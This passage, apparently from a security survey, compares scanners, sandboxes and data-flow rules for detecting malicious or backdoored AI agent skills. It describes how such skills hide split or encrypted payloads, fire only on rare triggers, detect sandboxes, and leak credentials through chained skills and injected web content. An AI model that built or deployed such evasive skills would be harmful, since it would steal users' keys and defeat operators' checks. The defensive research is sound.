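The scans found no poisoned weights, but that is weak evidence that nobody has published any. Both scans examined text and code, so they could have caught a skill like BadSkill only by its scripts. Etteib and colleagues also judged each skill separately and did not target scripts outside the main instruction file, and a split payload would be in those scripts.

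A model file can also contain malicious code, which is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights. Python's pickle format, for example, lets a file run commands when a program loads it. A scanner can look for such commands, and a format that stores only numbers and their descriptions avoids the problem. But a poisoned classifier works just as well in the safer format, so a file that passes the scan can still have a backdoor in its weights.

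### How a scanner examines a skill

The simplest scanners search for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. This is fast, but it can also flag legitimate installers, which use the same command. Data-flow analysis follows a value through the code, for example from a file of login keys to a function that sends data over the network. In model-based review, a language model reads the skill and judges whether its actions fit its stated purpose, but text in the skill can mislead the model.

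Wang and colleagues' scanner, MalSkills, combines these techniques and links the files of a skill. In their example, the instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file on its own could belong to a legitimate troubleshooting tool. MalSkills lists the sensitive operations in all three, such as reading a file or sending data. It then links operations that handle the same data and looks for harmful chains, here a path from the credentials to the upload.

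On 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. When fixed rules alone made the final judgement, without the language model, it caught 82% and wrongly flagged 49%, so the model helped mainly by recognising harmless skills. The choice of model also mattered. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, MalSkills caught 95% but wrongly flagged 24%.

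The team then scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. MalSkills flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400. The other 220 were 0.15% of the skills scanned, far below the 5% false-alarm rate in the test. The popular skills in the test may have been unusually hard to clear, so that rate does not reliably predict how many alarms a registry scan will produce.

### Risks between skills

A scanner that examines one skill at a time can miss harm that arises when an agent uses two together. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backup skill that copies login keys to a shared folder and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public service. Neither skill is malicious, but an attacker who controls a web page the agent reads could get the agent to run one after the other, leaking the keys.

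Their scanner builds a graph of the skills a user has installed. It links two skills if one writes a file the other reads, calls the other by name, or makes a decision the other acts on. A language model can suggest more links, and a second review checks each suspected problem against the skills' files.

On 1,325 sets of skills from the SCR-Bench benchmark, the scanner found 99.6% of the risky sets, and 98.7% of its alarms were correct. In a separate test of its components, fixed rules alone found 146 of 267 risky sets with no false alarms. Adding the language model's links raised detection to 99.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.0%. The review then lowered the false-alarm rate to 2.4%, but it also reduced detection to 95.4%.

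The scanner caught 95.9% of the positive cases in a 556-case test on single skills, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. The team then scanned 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories. Three analysts confirmed 53 of 59 problems within single skills, and the team demonstrated two more between skills. Most were weaknesses in legitimate skills rather than planted attacks.

The cross-skill results don't show how well the scanner would detect a payload that an attacker had split among several packages. Gandhi and colleagues describe such an attack, ColluSkill, but found no public copy of its attack chains. Their scanner might find the links through which the fragments travel if it had all the packages, but it could not follow a fragment into a remote service whose code it doesn't have.

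### How much the test set matters

Several studies have tested Cisco's skill scanner, with very different results. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested it with and without its optional language model. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a sandbox on synthetic skills and skills from registries.

| Study | Malicious skills in the test | Flagged | False-alarm rate |
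|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 622 from registries | 98.6% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 from known ClawHub incidents | 96% | 23% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, no language model | 80 from two public collections | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, with a language model | The same 80 | 85% | 67% |
| Ji and colleagues | 150 synthetic skills | 64% | 2% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 65 from their marketplace scan | 15% | 0 of 13 skills |

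Some of the variation comes from different settings and ways of counting. For example, the rates from Wang and colleagues leave out skills that the scanner rated only as suspicious. The choice of malicious skills probably matters more. The scanner did best on skills from registries and known campaigns, and worst on a sample that the researchers drew from their own detectors' alarms. Choosing a sample this way puts any other scanner at a disadvantage. The scanner also missed nearly all of Chen and colleagues' skills with encrypted instructions.

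The low rates matter most for attacks like SkillTrojan. Nobody has reported such an attack in a registry, so scanner makers have had little chance to study them. The guard models in the SkillTrojan study also did badly, but they were not built to examine packages.

### Running the skill in a sandbox

A skill can hide its purpose in its files, but it has to do something to cause harm. A sandbox test runs the skill and records its actions. Ji and colleagues built one called SkillDetonate, which works like this:

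1. An ordinary agent receives the skill and follows its instructions inside the sandbox.
2. A monitor records system calls, which are requests from a program to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.
3. If the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as one with login keys, the file system returns a unique marker in place of the contents.
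4. SkillDetonate follows the marked data. If a program reads it, every file the program writes afterwards also counts as marked, even if the program has compressed or encrypted the data. If the agent's model reads it, SkillDetonate looks for the marker in what the model later writes.
5. Two rules determine the verdict. Under the confidentiality rule, marked data may not go to a network address outside an approved list. Under the integrity rule, the skill may write only to approved folders and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

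A skill can also write new instructions for the agent during a run. SkillDetonate gives these to the agent as well, to observe their effects.

The main test used 150 synthetic malicious skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms. SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, or three in 150. With a fourth form included, it detected 94.8%. On the 622 registry skills, again in three forms, it detected 87.3% on average. Harmless registry skills may do more unusual things than those in the synthetic test, but the study gives no false-alarm rate for them.

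Without data-flow tracking, detection barely changed, but the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%, because many harmless skills read a sensitive file or open a network connection without sending the file anywhere.

Each test took about 153 seconds, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January 2026 to nearly 50,000 in April. Testing 50,000 skills once would take almost 90 days on one machine, or about a day on 90 machines. A registry could do that, but it would have to retest each skill whenever its author changed it.

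Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much sandbox records improve detection compared with reading a skill alone. A language model that received only the skill's contents caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of 60 harmless ones. When it also received the sandbox records, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. The complete system, which also used fixed patterns, caught 68 and wrongly flagged five.

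Some of that gain may come from a second model's opinion rather than from observed behaviour. The agent in this sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8, was told to refuse harmful actions and explain why, and the records included its explanations. A different model, Qwen3.5, gave the final verdict.

### A rule that works on fragments nobody can read

Data-flow rules can stop a split payload even if nobody recognises it. Suppose an agent uses three third-party tools, for weather, flights and exchange rates, and each result contains one encrypted fragment of a program. The agent's operator has set a rule that data from third-party tools may not reach an interpreter, the software that runs scripts.

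Give each piece of data x a label L(x), which is 1 if it comes from a third-party tool and 0 if it comes from a trusted source. If a program computes y from x₁ to xₙ, the result takes the highest label among its inputs:

L(y) = max(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ)).

The run then goes as follows:

1. The three results arrive, and the system labels each one 1 without examining its contents.
2. A script cuts out the fragments f₁, f₂ and f₃ and joins them. The joined text depends on data with label 1, so its label is also 1.
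3. The script decrypts the text with a key from its own package. Even if the key has label 0, the decrypted program p has the label max(1, 1, 1, 0) = 1.
4. The script passes p to the interpreter. The rule forbids this for data with label 1, so the system blocks the call.

The system never had to decide whether a fragment looked suspicious, as a per-step check would.

The scanner by Gandhi and colleagues applies a similar rule to a skill's code before installation. It treats text from the network as public but untrusted, so a skill may pass the text on but should not execute it. If the text goes through a function the scanner can't analyse, the result remains untrusted. To block a call during a run, the system also has to follow the data through scripts and files, as SkillDetonate does. A check on the agent's tool calls alone would cover the command that starts the script but not the program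 the script assembles.

The rule has to count the output of a skill's own scripts as third-party, because SkillTrojan's fragments come from those scripts. But the operator can't label the scripts themselves, because then no skill could run any code. BadSkill could therefore still get past the rule, since its payload is already in a script and no labelled data has to reach an interpreter. None of these studies tested such a rule on either attack.

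A strict rule would also block legitimate skills, because coding agents often download a project and run its tests, or install a package from the internet. When Wang and colleagues reviewed MalSkills' false alarms, they found many harmless skills that install software from remote sources. An operator can approve certain sources or ask the user each time, but an attacker could try to take over any approved source.

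An agent should still be able to pass a temperature to a chart program, because the temperature is data for the program and not part of its code. The tracking system has to distinguish data from code. If it labels everything a program writes after reading a third-party result, labels could spread to most of the files in a long run. This is less of a problem in a short sandbox test than for an agent that works all day.

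### When the trigger never occurs in the sandbox

A sandbox can report only what happens during the test. SkillDetonate missed some registry skills, mostly because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. Others needed a server or account that the sandbox lacked, and a few tests ran out of time.

A backdoor makes this much harder, because the test has to include its trigger. In the earlier example, 299 random requests would probably set off a two-setting trigger. At SkillDetonate's 153 seconds per test, running that many on one skill would take nearly 13 hours, and the 2,995 requests for a three-setting trigger would take more than five days. A skill may also be written to detect the sandbox and run harmlessly inside it.

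Ji and colleagues suggest an agent that deliberately follows every branch of a skill's instructions, much as malware analysts force a program down paths it would not normally take. Forcing branches in code could work well against BadSkill, because a tester could run the script's second branch and see the payload execute without knowing which settings trigger it. SkillTrojan would take more effort, because the tester would have to make several scripts produce their fragments before the last one could assemble them. Neither test appears to have been done.

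### What signatures, provenance and permissions add

A publisher signs a package by using a secret key to produce a code that depends on every file in it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these files. This protects users who know which key to expect if someone alters the package in transit or publishes a copy under a false name.

A signature shows who published a package, not how it behaves. The ClawHavoc account with 677 packages could have signed every one. Signatures would have helped only after the discovery, when a registry could block everything signed with the same key, and the attacker could get around that block by opening a new account.

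Ji and colleagues describe a simpler measure, which records a fingerprint of a skill's files when a scanner examines them and checks it before each run. This would prevent a skill from passing the scan and then changing its own files, but it would also break legitimate skills that update themselves. It can't detect a backdoor that was already there during the scan.

A provenance record states where a package came from, such as its source code and the process that built it. For a model-bearing skill, a useful record would also name the training data, the training program and the base model, which some forms of weight inspection need for comparison. But the record is only as reliable as whoever produced it. An attacker can leave a classifier's poisoned examples out of the listed training data unless an independent service ran the training and kept the data.

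Restricted permissions limit the damage even if nobody detects the attack. A summarising skill that can't open network connections can't send stolen files to anyone, whatever triggers it. It could still damage files it has permission to change. Two permitted skills can also do together what neither could alone, as with the backup and debugging skills.

The program that runs the agent has to impose these restrictions. Gandhi and colleagues point out that listing tools in a skill's description doesn't create a separate boundary around that skill. Restrictions on the agent also don't cover commands that users run in their own terminals, and some ClawHavoc skills asked users to run such commands.

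Public evidence on what registries require is incomplete and partly out of date. Some registries scan packages, but others don't. The registry scans described here include no report of a registry that requires signatures or provenance records, so it is unclear whether any of the main registries requires them as of October 2026.

Wang and colleagues report that in about March 2026, the registry ClawHub used the malware service VirusTotal alongside its own checks, and the registry Skills.sh used scanners from three security companies. A third registry, Skills Directory, also claimed to run security checks. The team still found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on the three registries.
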